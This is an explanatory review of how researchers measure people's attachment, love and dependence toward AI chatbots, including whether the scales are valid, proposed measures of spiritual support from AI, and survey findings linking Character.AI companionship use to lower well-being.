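Most scales of attachment to AI draw on attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. Harvard D3, a research institute, lists four signs of attachment: wanting to be near someone, feeling distress when separated from them, turning to them for comfort (a safe haven), and drawing enough security from them to explore the world (a secure base). Adults also differ in attachment style. Those high in attachment anxiety worry about abandonment and seek reassurance, while those high in attachment avoidance keep their distance.

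*Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) presents the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), which is built around these two styles. *Attachment to artificial intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2025) presents a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that measures emotional closeness, social substitution (relying on AI for social support) and normative regard (treating AI with care and politeness). Cheng and Yu (2026) published a different 15-item scale under the same name.

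*Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its Love Attitudes Scale toward AI on a theory of six styles of romantic love. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) draws the items in its Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) from interviews with 52 people who had emotional relationships with AI. *Development and Validation of a Measurement Toolkit for Emotional and Relational Engagement* (2026) presents separate scales for what young adults use AI for, which emotional qualities they see in it and how attached they are to it.

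| Scale | Participants | What it measures | Tests passed | Tests missing or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Attachment Scale (Kasturiratna and Hartanto) | 1,259 in Singapore and the US, over five studies | Emotional closeness, social substitution, normative regard | Agreement with related measures, separation from different ones, retest | Equal functioning in both countries, observed behaviour |
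| AI Attachment Scale (Cheng and Yu) | 531 and 375 | Emotional support, separation distress, secure base | Structure in a second study, link to intentions | Retest, equal functioning across groups, observed behaviour |
| EHARS (Yang and Oshio) | Pilots of 56 and 63, then 242, all Chinese | Anxiety and avoidance toward AI (7 items) | Structure in a new sample, one-month retest, some expected links | Separation from different measures, equal functioning, observed behaviour |
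| Love Attitudes Scale toward AI (Li and colleagues) | 383, 311 and 205 in China | Six love styles (24 items) | Structure in a new sample, links to related measures | Retest, equal functioning, observed behaviour |
| HAABI (Chen and colleagues) | 673 in China | Emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy (20 items) | Structure in a split sample, links to related measures | Retest, equal functioning, observed behaviour |
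| Toolkit for young adults | 1,406 students at 26 universities in Shanghai | Three scales: use, perceived qualities, attachment | Structure in a split sample, separation from different measures, links to outside measures | Retest, equal functioning, observed behaviour |

For both AI Attachment Scales and the toolkit, the last column lists tests missing from the abstracts, though the full papers may include some of them.

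### Testing the structure in new people

Like Banks, most of these researchers found their factors in one group of people and ran a confirmatory factor analysis in another. EHARS is short enough to show how such a test works. Its seven items have 28 variances and covariances, which describe how much the answers vary and how far they vary together. The two-factor model must reproduce these from 15 estimates: seven loadings, seven error variances and one correlation between the factors. That leaves 13 degrees of freedom (df), which are the model's chances to be wrong. A statistic called chi-square measures the mismatch, and for a correct model it should be about as large as the degrees of freedom. The RMSEA turns any excess into an index of misfit:

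RMSEA = √((chi-square − df) / (df × (n − 1)))

Yang and Oshio obtained a chi-square of 15.47 with 13 degrees of freedom in a sample of 242 people. The RMSEA is therefore √((15.47 − 13) / (13 × 241)), or about 0.028, which is a very good result, well below the usual limit of 0.08.

The items form two groups, but this does not show that the groups are named accurately. All four "anxiety" items concern wanting affection or strong feelings from AI, and none mentions a fear of being abandoned. "Wish for affection" would describe them just as well.

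Chen and colleagues surveyed 474 people who regarded AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member, and randomly split them into two halves. In one half, the researchers found four factors: emotional realism (the feeling that the bond is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment (confiding in the AI and comforting it) and romantic intimacy. The same four-factor model fitted the other half acceptably (RMSEA = 0.056, CFI = 0.919), and a single-factor model fitted much worse.

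Because both halves come from the same survey, the structure may hold only for people like those surveyed. Li and colleagues recruited 311 new people for their confirmatory analysis and found a good fit (RMSEA 0.050, CFI 0.957), but they used the same Chinese survey platform as before.

### Agreement with related measures and separation from others

A new attachment scale has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those from similar scales. Chen and colleagues found that HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with anxiety and −0.38 with avoidance on EHARS, both in the direction they expected.

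Error in the answers weakens any correlation between two scales. To estimate the correlation without that error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Alpha is 0.905 for HAABI and 0.885 for the anxiety items, so the correlation rises from 0.54 to about 0.60. At that level, the two scores would share only 36% of their variation, so researchers cannot use one scale in place of the other.

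Findings from different scales also differ on whether people's attachment to AI resembles their attachment to other people. Yang and Oshio found that anxiety toward AI correlated at only 0.17 with anxiety toward people, and that avoidance of AI was unrelated to avoidance of people (0.00). In Cheng and Yu's data, anxiously attached people were more attached to AI (a coefficient of 0.44) and avoidant people were less attached (−0.53). These figures are not directly comparable, because Yang and Oshio correlated each style with its AI counterpart, while Cheng and Yu predicted overall attachment to AI from several traits at once. Still, how much attachment style appears to matter could depend on which scale a researcher chooses.

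A scale should also be distinct from measures of other things, a property called discriminant validity. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), for example, includes Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale as a contrast, because how carefully people check AI's answers should differ from how attached they feel to it.

The factors within a scale also need to be distinct. By a common rule, a factor should explain more of the variation in its own items than it shares with any other factor. One of the six love styles, storge (friendship-based love), failed this test, though it passed a more lenient one. It explained an average of 42% of the variation in its own items but shared 51% of its variation with another style. Li and colleagues suggest that the items varied too little because almost everyone scored high, with an average of 5.52 out of 7. That could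 explain the weak loadings, but not the strong overlap with another style.

### Stability over time

Attachment should not change much from week to week unless something happens, so researchers give the scale to the same people twice and correlate the scores. When Yang and Oshio did this a month apart, apparently with 108 people, the correlation was 0.69 for both anxiety and avoidance. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.58 and 0.78.

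Some of the instability probably comes from noise in the answers. The anxiety items had an alpha of 0.90 in the pilot study but only 0.69 in the main one. Noise limits how strongly scores can correlate with scores from a month later, so a retest correlation of 0.69 is about as high as could be expected, and people's feelings may have changed very little.

Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, retested 55 people after one week and found satisfactory stability. After a week, though, some people may remember and repeat their earlier answers. If researchers wait a year, they cannot easily tell whether answers changed because the scale is unreliable or because the person's relationship with the AI changed.

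A retest correlation also does not detect changes that affect everyone equally. If an update made a chatbot colder and every user's attachment score fell by one point, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Predicting what people do

If a scale measures attachment, people who score high on it should also behave differently from those who score low. Cheng and Yu found that attachment predicted behavioural intentions fairly strongly (coefficient 0.50), but people do not always do what they intend. Chen and colleagues asked about current use and found that HAABI scores were more closely related to the share of conversations that were emotional (0.44) than to time spent per day (0.27). This supports the scale, because a person can spend hours doing homework with a chatbot without feeling attached to it.

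The evidence for EHARS is weaker. Yang and Oshio expected people high in anxiety toward AI to use it more often, but found no relationship (−0.03). Avoidant people used it less, as predicted, but avoidance accounted for only about 3% of the variation in use.

All these results rely on what people say about themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a simple way to observe behaviour instead. At the end of an experiment, researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or end the study immediately. Saying goodbye takes a little time, so it may reveal more than agreeing with a statement does, although some people would do it out of politeness or curiosity.

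Researchers also compare groups that should score differently. People who called AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5 on HAABI, those who called it a confidant 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member 4.17. The differences are large but are weak evidence that the scale is valid, since someone who has just described a chatbot as a partner will naturally agree that the relationship feels real.

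Li and colleagues compared people who had and had not had an AI lover. Those with experience scored higher on friendship-based and selfless love, and those without it scored higher on playful and obsessive love. Li and colleagues counted all these differences as support for the scale, but they had not predicted which group would score higher on each kind of love. The test was not very demanding, because a difference in either direction could have counted as support.

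### Whether items work the same way for everyone

Before comparing two groups' scores, researchers need to know that the items work the same way in both, which is called measurement invariance. To test for it, they add an intercept to the factor-analysis equation:

item = intercept + loading × factor + error

Researchers check whether the items form the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings are equal across groups, and finally whether the intercepts are equal. An item's intercept is the answer expected from someone with an average level of attachment, if the factor has a mean of zero.

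Unequal intercepts can make equally attached groups appear to differ in attachment. Suppose people in two countries are equally attached to AI, but good manners matter more in one of them. On a question about being polite to a chatbot, people there might average 3.5 out of 5 instead of 3. The extra half point would come from etiquette but look like attachment. This is a realistic concern for Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale, which they developed in Singapore and the United States and which includes politeness toward AI.

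Translation can also alter a scale. The Large Language Model Dependency Scale has 12 items in English, but Coşkun Aslan and colleagues kept only 11 in Turkish. They dropped a reverse-worded item stating that the respondent doesn't expect the AI to understand them, doesn't share their feelings with it and uses it only as a tool. A person who shares feelings with a chatbot but expects no understanding has no good way to answer this item. Because the Turkish version omits it, total scores in the two languages are not directly comparable, and even the 11 shared items could work differently.

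Researchers who have tested invariance have mostly compared men and women. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested their five-item scale on 5,855 participants and found that it worked equally well across sex and stage of schooling. *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)* reports the same result across sex for a Peruvian scale about using AI to manage emotions, but leaves testing in other cultures for later research.

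*Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) tested a set of pictures that show how far people see AI as part of themselves. It compared about 111 men and 84 women in a sample of 195 students. With groups this small, a scale can pass such a comparison because there is too little data to detect a difference.

Chen and colleagues compared men and women without testing whether both groups interpret the items the same way. Men scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on emotional realism and 0.21 higher on romantic intimacy. These gaps are small and could reflect differences in interpretation.

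### How theory shapes the results

Researchers find the dimensions of the theory they start from, whether those are anxiety and avoidance in attachment theory or the six styles in a theory of love. This is partly because factor analysis can only group the items that researchers have written. Yang and Oshio began with ten items for anxiety and ten for avoidance. Li and colleagues set their software to extract six factors, then kept the four best items for each.

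In *Development and psychometric evaluation of the AI emotional engagement scale*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) started from a theory of product design with three levels: first impressions, the experience of use, and personal meaning. They found three factors.

These analyses could have failed, because items can scatter across factors or fail to separate into distinct ones. Their success therefore gives some support to each theory, but it does not show that people's relationships with AI have exactly two, three or six parts. The results don't contradict each other, since the same person can want reassurance from an AI partner, admire its looks and value its advice.

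Theory also affects what the scores seem to mean. One of the love styles is Eros, or passionate love. Li and colleagues decided after pilot studies that its emotional side did not fit AI, so their Eros items cover only the appeal of an AI lover's appearance. They also redefined Pragma, or practical love, as interest in the help an AI lover can give, since a chatbot has no family background or education to consider. Participants scored high on Eros, and Li and colleagues concluded that people seek passionate relationships with AI. The items support the narrower conclusion that people would like an AI lover to be attractive.

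Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of influence by starting with interviews. They sorted what people said into six themes, which became four factors in the survey. Two of the themes, the sense that the AI has a mind of its own and the sense that the relationship is genuine, were combined into one factor, emotional realism, based on the survey answers.

Even so, 35 of the 52 interviewees described the AI as a romantic partner, so romance was very likely to become a theme. A study of people who confide in ChatGPT after work might have produced no romantic factor.

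### Shared names and overlapping scales

Psychologists call it the "jingle" fallacy when researchers assume that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name. This mistake is easy to make with the two AI Attachment Scales. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale has a factor for politeness and Cheng and Yu's does not, so a polite user with no emotional bond could score higher on the first.

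Similar names can also cause confusion. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use of conversational AI* describes another "AI attachment scale", adapted for students who use AI to learn. Cheng and Yu abbreviate their scale to AIAS, but the AIAS-4, which Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested in Poland, the UK and the US, measures general attitudes toward AI. Someone can have a very favourable attitude toward AI without feeling attached to any chatbot.

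The "jangle" fallacy is the opposite error, in which researchers assume that scales measure different things because their names differ. Xu and colleagues distinguish emotional engagement from attachment, yet their definition of engagement includes "behavioral attachment". *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* presents a measure of trust that also covers emotional validation and a symbolic bond with AI.

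Whether an answer looks healthy can depend on the scale's label. In the Large Language Model Dependency Scale, agreeing that AI "helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" raises a person's score for relational dependency. Elon University's survey used a very similar statement about chatting with AI to feel less alone, but only to describe what companion users do. A person who agrees may be dependent, or may just have had a comforting conversation on a bad evening.

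In *Seeking romance with a companion chatbot*, Hartanto told Jones that without valid measures, researchers can hardly tell whether they are studying attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general use of technology. The most direct remedy is to give competing scales to the same people, as Chen and colleagues did with HAABI and EHARS. If two scales correlate almost perfectly after correction for measurement error, one of them is probably unnecessary.

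### Why researchers borrow items from human relationships

Yang and Oshio adapted all seven EHARS items from scales about people or pets. They reasoned that anxiety and avoidance had already proved useful for describing relationships with partners, friends, caregivers and pets, and that researchers had validated both dimensions in China. Adapting existing items also makes it easier to compare how someone relates to a chatbot with how they relate to other people.

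The researchers acknowledged important differences between AI and people, such as that AI cannot give a hug or choose to leave. They also wrote new items based on users' own accounts, including one about the worry of becoming dependent on AI, but dropped all of them after the exploratory analysis. That analysis had only 63 participants for 20 items, about three per item, so chance may have influenced which items were kept.

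Before building the scale, Yang and Oshio asked 56 people whether AI served the functions of an attachment figure. They report that 77% used it as a safe haven, but they counted anyone who chose either of two items. 75% would count on AI for advice and only 20% wanted to be with it when upset, so most of the 77% may have wanted only useful advice.

The 75% figure for a secure base does not match the published answers. Nine of the 56 people would tell AI first about an achievement and 22 felt they could always count on it, so at most 31 people, or 55%, chose either answer. Waseda University, where the researchers work, cautioned in its press release that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

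*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes how researchers replaced romantic partners with AI in an existing scale of emotional dependence, to keep its core meaning while making it suitable for adolescents. Five experts reviewed the new wording. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* uses a social support scale in which AI chat tools replace "people online", but warns that this is more than a minor change of wording, since support from a person implies that someone chose to help.

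Li and colleagues wrote new items because earlier researchers had put "AI" into questions about human love and ended up asking about gifts and visits to each other's homes. Broderick, a student at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, objects that Kasturiratna and Hartanto based their items on theories of attachment to pets, which Broderick considers a different kind of bond from attachment to AI. A dog has feelings but, unlike a chatbot, cannot discuss a divorce.

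Items about human relationships can also miss what troubles AI users most. Of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed, 33 described distress at the AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory. Scales written for couples have no items about memory loss, because people seldom fear that a spouse will suddenly forget their marriage.

### Who took part, and with which chatbots

Most participants were young and recruited online or at universities. The average age was 19 in the Shanghai toolkit, 23 in Chen and colleagues' survey and 24 in the main EHARS study. The scales may work differently for a retired widower who talks to Replika every evening, and these samples probably contain very few people like him.

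Only 341 of the 899 people in Li and colleagues' three samples had ever had an AI lover. The other 558 imagined one, which the researchers allowed because the original scale of human love styles also accepts imagined answers. The six factors may therefore describe how people think about love with AI more than how they experience it. To find out, the researchers would need to test the factor structure separately among people who have had an AI lover.

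Chatbots also change after researchers validate a scale. Yang and Oshio collected their data in April and May 2024, and Chen and colleagues held their interviews in May and June 2025, shortly before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. One EHARS item is "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." If a newer model is warmer without prompting, users have less reason to ask, and their scores may fall even as they grow more attached. Similarly, an item about fear of losing the AI's memory could become a weaker measure of attachment if chatbots no longer lose their memory.

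## What measures of spiritual support capture and miss

Researchers have built scales for attachment to AI, love for it and dependence on it, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a tested scale of spiritual support from AI. Mental health researchers are further ahead. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale*, for example, presents a five-item scale of attitudes toward using chatbots for mental health support. The polls on faith and AI relied on single questions, and the closest tested scales measure something other than spiritual support.

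### The nearest instruments

In *Attitude Scale Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Religious Fields*, Koç and Akkaya Türkol (2025) present a Turkish scale from Istanbul University. They gave it to 354 students and academics who were likely to know about AI, and then to another 315. Its 29 items form four factors (anxiety, benefit, trust and doubt). The model fitted the second sample acceptably (RMSEA 0.06, CFI 0.91), and reliability was 0.94 for the whole scale and 0.83 to 0.91 for the factors. The 0.94 is high largely because the scale is long, since 29 items reach that figure with an average correlation between items of only about 0.35.

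The scale measures what people think of AI in religious life, not what they get from it. A theology professor can score high on benefit without ever having asked a chatbot about God, and a student who asks ChatGPT about fasting every day can score high on doubt. Still, separate scores for trust and anxiety would help researchers study people like Barna's practising Christians, many of whom trust AI with spiritual growth and also worry that it misreads scripture.

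*Development, Network Analysis, and Validation of the Ethical–Spiritual Algorithmic Trust Calibration Scale* (Gharaibeh, Al-Rousan and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale from Jordan that measures how far teachers trust educational AI on ethical and spiritual grounds. Twelve experts reviewed the items, and at least ten had to consider an item essential for it to be kept. A survey of 666 teachers then produced 48 items in six factors, one of which is "Spiritual Coherence Perception". The scale passed more tests than most scales of attachment to AI, including a retest and a comparison of men and women. But it does not measure spiritual support, since a teacher can find classroom software compatible with their values without seeking comfort from it.

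The Eudaimonic Exchange factor in Banks's machine companionship scale describes what people get from AI, with items on growth, fulfilment and meaning, but none of its items mentions faith, prayer, God or anything sacred. Banks interprets high scores as personal fulfilment and accomplishment, not necessarily as a sense of connection to something beyond oneself. A person could score equally high whether a chatbot helps them write a novel or pray.

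Robotics research has a similar gap. *What about spiritual needs?* (Simmerlein and Tretter, 2024) discusses a study of older adults and DarumaTO-3, a robot modelled on a Japanese Buddhist doll. The study examined how usable, lifelike, likable and uncanny the robot seemed, but did not explore in detail whether people told it their fears, prayed with it or felt less lonely.

### The limits of single questions

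A single question can combine several subjects. Elon's question about "spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs", for example, does not distinguish between a person who debates Stoicism with a chatbot and one who asks it for a prayer before surgery.

Researchers also have trouble estimating how reliable a single question is. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, is based on correlations between items, so it needs at least two. Researchers can instead ask the same people the question again later, but they can't easily tell whether different answers reflect carelessness or real changes in use.

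Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose spiritual support from AI truly correlates at 0.30 with well-being, and the well-being scale has a reliability of 0.85. If researchers measure support with one item whose reliability is 0.50, they should expect to observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.50 × 0.85), or about 0.20. Four equally good items would have a combined reliability of 0.80 and raise the expected correlation to about 0.25. Extra items would not help if each one mixed religion with philosophy, because the scale would only measure that mixture more consistently.

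Changes in wording also make results harder to compare. Zheng et al. used one item in each of two studies to measure whether people see chatbots as moral authorities. In the first, participants rated the statement that chatbots are "trusted authorities for giving accurate moral advice". In the second, the researchers rephrased the statement as a question and dropped the word "accurate".

After adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics, people who more often prayed and attended services gave chatbots more authority in the first study (coefficient 0.20) but not clearly in the second (0.07). The difference could be due to chance, the new wording or the new participants. If Zheng et al. had used several items and left some unchanged, they could have checked whether responses to the reworded item differed from responses to the rest.

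Simmerlein and Tretter note that no definition of "spiritual" is universally accepted. Religiosity usually refers to the beliefs and rituals of an established religion, while spirituality usually refers to personal beliefs and practices that give life meaning, often outside organised religion.

Existing questionnaires differ just as much. Huijs and colleagues (2026, *Spirituality Studies*) list items from several of them, including one about "a personal relationship with a power greater than myself" and another about a sense of awe at life and the universe. An atheist could reject the first and agree strongly with the second.

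A non-believer who has spent weeks asking AI what makes life worth living might tell a pollster that they don't use it for anything spiritual. A churchgoer who has asked it for the date of Easter might say that they do. A comparison of believers' and non-believers' answers would then partly measure how each group understands the word "spiritual".

### Two established measures

Researchers in health and religion have faced some of these problems for decades. The Functional Assessment of Chronic Illness Therapy–Spiritual Well-Being scale (FACIT-Sp-12) measures how people with serious or chronic illness are doing spiritually. *Measurement of Spiritual Wellbeing in an Australian Hospital Population* describes the scale's broad idea of spirituality, which includes a search for meaning and a connection with something transcendent.

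The scale has four items for each of three dimensions, and patients rate each item from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much") for the past seven days. *The longitudinal effects of faith and meaning on quality of life*, a study of women with breast cancer, gives an example from each:

- Meaning: "I have a reason for living"
- Peace: "I feel a sense of harmony within myself"
- Faith: "I find strength in my faith or spiritual beliefs"

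The scale's developers originally combined Meaning and Peace. Later researchers found that three factors fitted better, though the question remains open, according to the Australian study. Reliability also varies between groups. In *Unmet Spiritual Needs, Spiritual Wellbeing and Support Satisfaction of End-of-Life Patients*, alpha was 0.86 for Faith but only 0.63 for Meaning.

A more serious problem is that Meaning may overlap with ordinary mental health. *The Relationship Between Spiritual Well-Being and Fear of COVID-19 Among Cancer Patients* analyses the three dimensions separately because two scholars, Koenig and Carey, warned of this "contamination". A depressed person may see no reason for living, whatever their beliefs. If people who consult chatbots about God scored low on Meaning, the result might only show that depressed people are more likely to consult chatbots.

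The Brief RCOPE measures how people use religion to cope with major stress. Pargament, Feuille and Burdzy (2011), in *The Brief RCOPE*, call it the most commonly used measure of religious coping. Its 14 items grew out of interviews with people in crisis. Some items cover positive coping, such as looking for a stronger connection with God, and others cover negative coping, such as wondering whether one has been abandoned by God. Researchers who counted only how often people turned to religion in a crisis would miss this difference.

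### Putting a chatbot into the questions

Neither measure includes a source of support that researchers could swap for a chatbot. Most FACIT-Sp-12 items describe a person's state but not its cause, and the Brief RCOPE concerns a person's relationship with God. *The Perceived Spiritual Support Scale (PSSS)* (2021) has the same problem, because it defines spiritual support as an inner resource that people draw from a close relationship with a higher power, such as God, a cosmic force or ancestral spirits.

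If researchers simply replaced God or faith with AI, they would change the subject, as these invented rewordings show.

| Original content | Simple replacement | What the replacement measures | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding strength in one's faith | "I find strength in AI" | Reliance on AI | "Talking to AI helps me find strength in my faith" |
| Looking for a stronger connection with God | "I looked for a stronger connection with AI" | Attachment to AI | "I used AI to look for a stronger connection with God" |
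| Wondering whether God has abandoned one | "I wondered whether AI had abandoned me" | Perhaps a reaction to a withdrawn model | "When I felt abandoned by God, I turned to AI" |

The first two better wordings treat AI as a means of reaching something else, while in the third it may be a substitute. The Christian on Reddit with unanswered prayers would probably agree with the third, and might also agree with the first because ChatGPT's advice was faith-based. Researchers need both kinds of item to distinguish people who use AI within their religion from those who use it in place of their religion.

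Researchers adapting existing spirituality scales for surveys of AI users would need to change some practical details. One FACIT-Sp-12 item is about things turning out all right whatever happens with the person's illness, which makes no sense for healthy users. A seven-day recall period would miss people who consult AI only around a religious holiday or after a death. Non-believers would need a "does not apply" option for items about God.

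Questionnaire items need to be retested in a new population, even when they are unchanged. In *Exploring the associations between resilience and psychological well-being among South Africans*, the factors accounted for 54% to 90% of the variation in most FACIT-Sp-12 items, but only 9% and 18% in two others. Both of those items are worded negatively, and one is "I have trouble finding peace of mind".

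Measures of support from other people may also be hard to adapt to chatbots. Levine, Vong and Yoo (2015), in *Development and Initial Validation of a Spiritual Support Subscale*, added spiritual support to the Medical Outcomes Study's social support survey, in which people rate how often different kinds of support are available when needed. Because a chatbot is available at any hour, nearly every user could give it the top rating, including those it has never helped.

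For many purposes, researchers could use the FACIT-Sp-12 unchanged as an outcome measure, alongside separate questions about AI that they would have to write.

### Six illustrative items

The items below are untested examples and are not ready for use as a questionnaire. Respondents would say how often each statement had been true in the past three months, from "never" to "very often". This format reduces acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, but people remember three months less exactly than a week.

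| What the item covers | Illustrative item | Someone who might answer "often" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "I asked AI to explain what a religion teaches." | A student writing essays on Buddhism |
| Practice | "I used AI to help me pray or meditate." | A parent who wants a new bedtime prayer each week |
| Comfort through belief | "When I was upset, AI reminded me of beliefs that comfort me." | A widow who asks for passages about life after death |
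| Comfort from the conversation | "When I was upset, I felt better after talking to AI." | An atheist going through a divorce |
| Meaning | "Talking to AI helped me work out what makes my life worthwhile." | A retired engineer with no religion |
| Authority | "I let AI's answer settle what I should believe." | A believer who no longer takes questions to an imam |

None of the items contains the word "spiritual", so respondents do not have to decide what it covers. The fourth item measures ordinary emotional support for comparison. If people answered the two comfort items almost identically, researchers would have little reason to treat spiritual comfort as separate.

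A religion and health questionnaire in the PhenX Toolkit, a collection of research measures, is a precedent for measuring spiritual support in parts. It has separate scores for meaning, coping, religious support and private practices, among others. A single question about using AI for faith would miss disagreement over what role AI should play. Huang and colleagues found that some Reddit users who discussed spiritual and moral questions with AI valued it as a partner in reasoning, while others doubted that it should shape anyone's religious beliefs at all.

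The draft's second item combines prayer and meditation, which researchers would have to separate if people treat them differently. The list also omits some of the spiritual needs that Simmerlein and Tretter describe, such as forgiveness, guilt and looking back over one's life. A sensible first step would be to ask around 20 people, both believers and non-believers, to say aloud what each item brings to mind.

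### Results that would show the items are distinct

If two items measure the same thing, they should correlate about as strongly as their reliability allows. Suppose a retest shows that the information and authority items each have a reliability of 0.60. A correlation of 0.55 between them would rise to 0.92 after correction for measurement error (0.55 / 0.60), which would suggest that they measure almost the same thing. A correlation of 0.30 would rise to only 0.50, which would mean that they share about a quarter of their variation.

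A proper test would need about four items for each of the six kinds, or 24 in all. By the rule of thumb of ten respondents per item, it would require 240 people who use AI in these ways. Only about 7% of internet users in Elon's survey had explored their beliefs with AI, so researchers would have to screen roughly 3,400 people, then find a second sample to confirm the result. If the six kinds are distinct, a six-factor model should fit the second sample clearly better than a one-factor model.

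Some of the six might merge. Meaning and comfort through belief could turn out to be a single factor, much as the FACIT-Sp-12 originally combined Meaning and Peace. Researchers should then combine them, even though they sound different.

The scores should also relate differently to other measures. Practice scores should be higher among people who pray more often, and meaning scores should be higher among people who say they are searching for a purpose. Pastors should score fairly high on information and low on authority, since many in Barna's survey used AI to prepare for Bible study but few would trust it with spiritual growth. If pastors who scored high on information scored equally high on authority, the authority items would probably be measuring use of AI rather than trust in it.

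Before comparing believers' and non-believers' total scores, researchers need to check separately that the items work the same way in both groups. Two people may rely on AI equally for comfort and meaning, but only the one who prays can score high on an item about prayer. If the items work differently, the comparison would mostly show who is religious.

Researchers could also test the authority items against behaviour. They could show participants a chatbot's explanation of a verse, with a clear mistake in the explanation and a link to the full passage, and record who opens the link. People who score high on authority should check less often than people who score high only on information. Researchers would have to correct the mistake afterwards, especially for participants who had believed it.

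## Companion use and well-being at one point in time

People who use a chatbot mainly for companionship report lower well-being, on average, than people who use the same chatbot for fun or practical help. Yet in another survey, the people who felt closest to their AI companion were the least lonely. Both surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show why these answers are related.

### Finding companionship on Character.AI

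For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Yutong Zhang's team surveyed 1,131 US adults, recruited through Prolific, who used Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters and other personas. All had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. About three quarters were 35 or younger.

The researchers looked for companionship in three ways and got very different figures.

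| Evidence | What counted as companionship | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Choosing "social/relational" as the primary use | 11.8% of 1,131 users |
| Description of the relationship | Using words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 users |
| Chat histories | At least one conversation classed as companionship | 92.9% of 237 users who donated chats |

The first figure is low partly because people could choose only one purpose. Someone who started for entertainment and continued for company had to pick one.

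The second figure may be too high. People described the relationship in a few keywords, and the question included "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of the four count as companionship, and some people may have repeated them.

The third test is the easiest to pass, since donors shared about 20 conversations each and only one had to qualify. Language models summarised and sorted the conversations, and the summaries do not always distinguish real troubles from fiction. One conversation classed as emotional support was with a "wise and experienced being" about carrying on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like a fantasy story. The team therefore used a stricter measure to analyse well-being, the share of each donor's conversations that involved companionship.

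### How large the difference in well-being was

The team measured well-being with six statements, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely" (reverse-scored), and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. People whose main purpose was companionship scored 0.48 points lower (95% confidence interval: 0.25 to 0.70) than other users of the same age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use. People who described their chatbot in companionship terms scored 0.32 points lower. Among donors, well-being was also lower when more of the conversations involved companionship.

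The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but its models have a baseline of about 4.6, which makes sense only if well-being stayed on the seven-point scale. Judging by the published statistics for the six statements, 0.48 points is a modest difference, a little over a third of a standard deviation. All the factors in the model together explained only about 14% of the variation in well-being.

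The difference fell to 0.28 points when the researchers controlled for self-disclosure instead of intensity of use, and to 0.22 points when they controlled for the size of people's social networks instead. The half-point gap therefore applies to people who use chatbots equally intensively.

More intensive use was itself associated with higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation increase in the intensity score. Because that score includes pride in using chatbots, the association may partly reflect that people who feel good about a hobby also feel good in general. The analysis of the donated chats did not confirm the association.

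### Intensity and self-disclosure

The gap in well-being between companionship users and everyone else was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or felt comfortable telling them personal things. The table shows the gap in points, based on the model's coefficients and people's stated main purpose.

| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
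|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Self-disclosure | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

Among people who used chatbots for other purposes, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity of use. Among companionship users, the difference was close to zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Intensive companionship users were therefore about as well off as light ones, but they lacked the higher well-being found among people who used chatbots intensively for other purposes.

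Among companionship users, those who scored higher on self-disclosure reported lower well-being, by about 0.30 points for each standard deviation of self-disclosure. The self-disclosure scale measures how comfortable people feel about opening up, not what they say. One of its statements is "I feel less shy when communicating with a character chatbot." People who are very shy around others have more reason to agree, and shyness could also lower their well-being.

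Both patterns depend on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main purpose. Neither appeared clearly when the researchers used people's descriptions instead. In the chat data, the result for intensity was also unclear, and the model for self-disclosure produced no estimate.

### Friends and family offline

Zhang's team asked how many relatives and friends people felt able to talk to about private matters. People with fewer such confidants were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship (about three percentage points per standard deviation) and more willing to confide in them. Network size was far more strongly related to well-being than using chatbots for companionship was, with a difference of about half a point in well-being per standard deviation.

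The researchers found no sign that companionship use was more positively linked to well-being among people with small social networks than among people with large ones. That pattern would be expected if chatbots made up for missing friends. The estimated difference was 0.07 points (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28), and the data were about 6.6 times as likely under a model with no difference as under a model with one.

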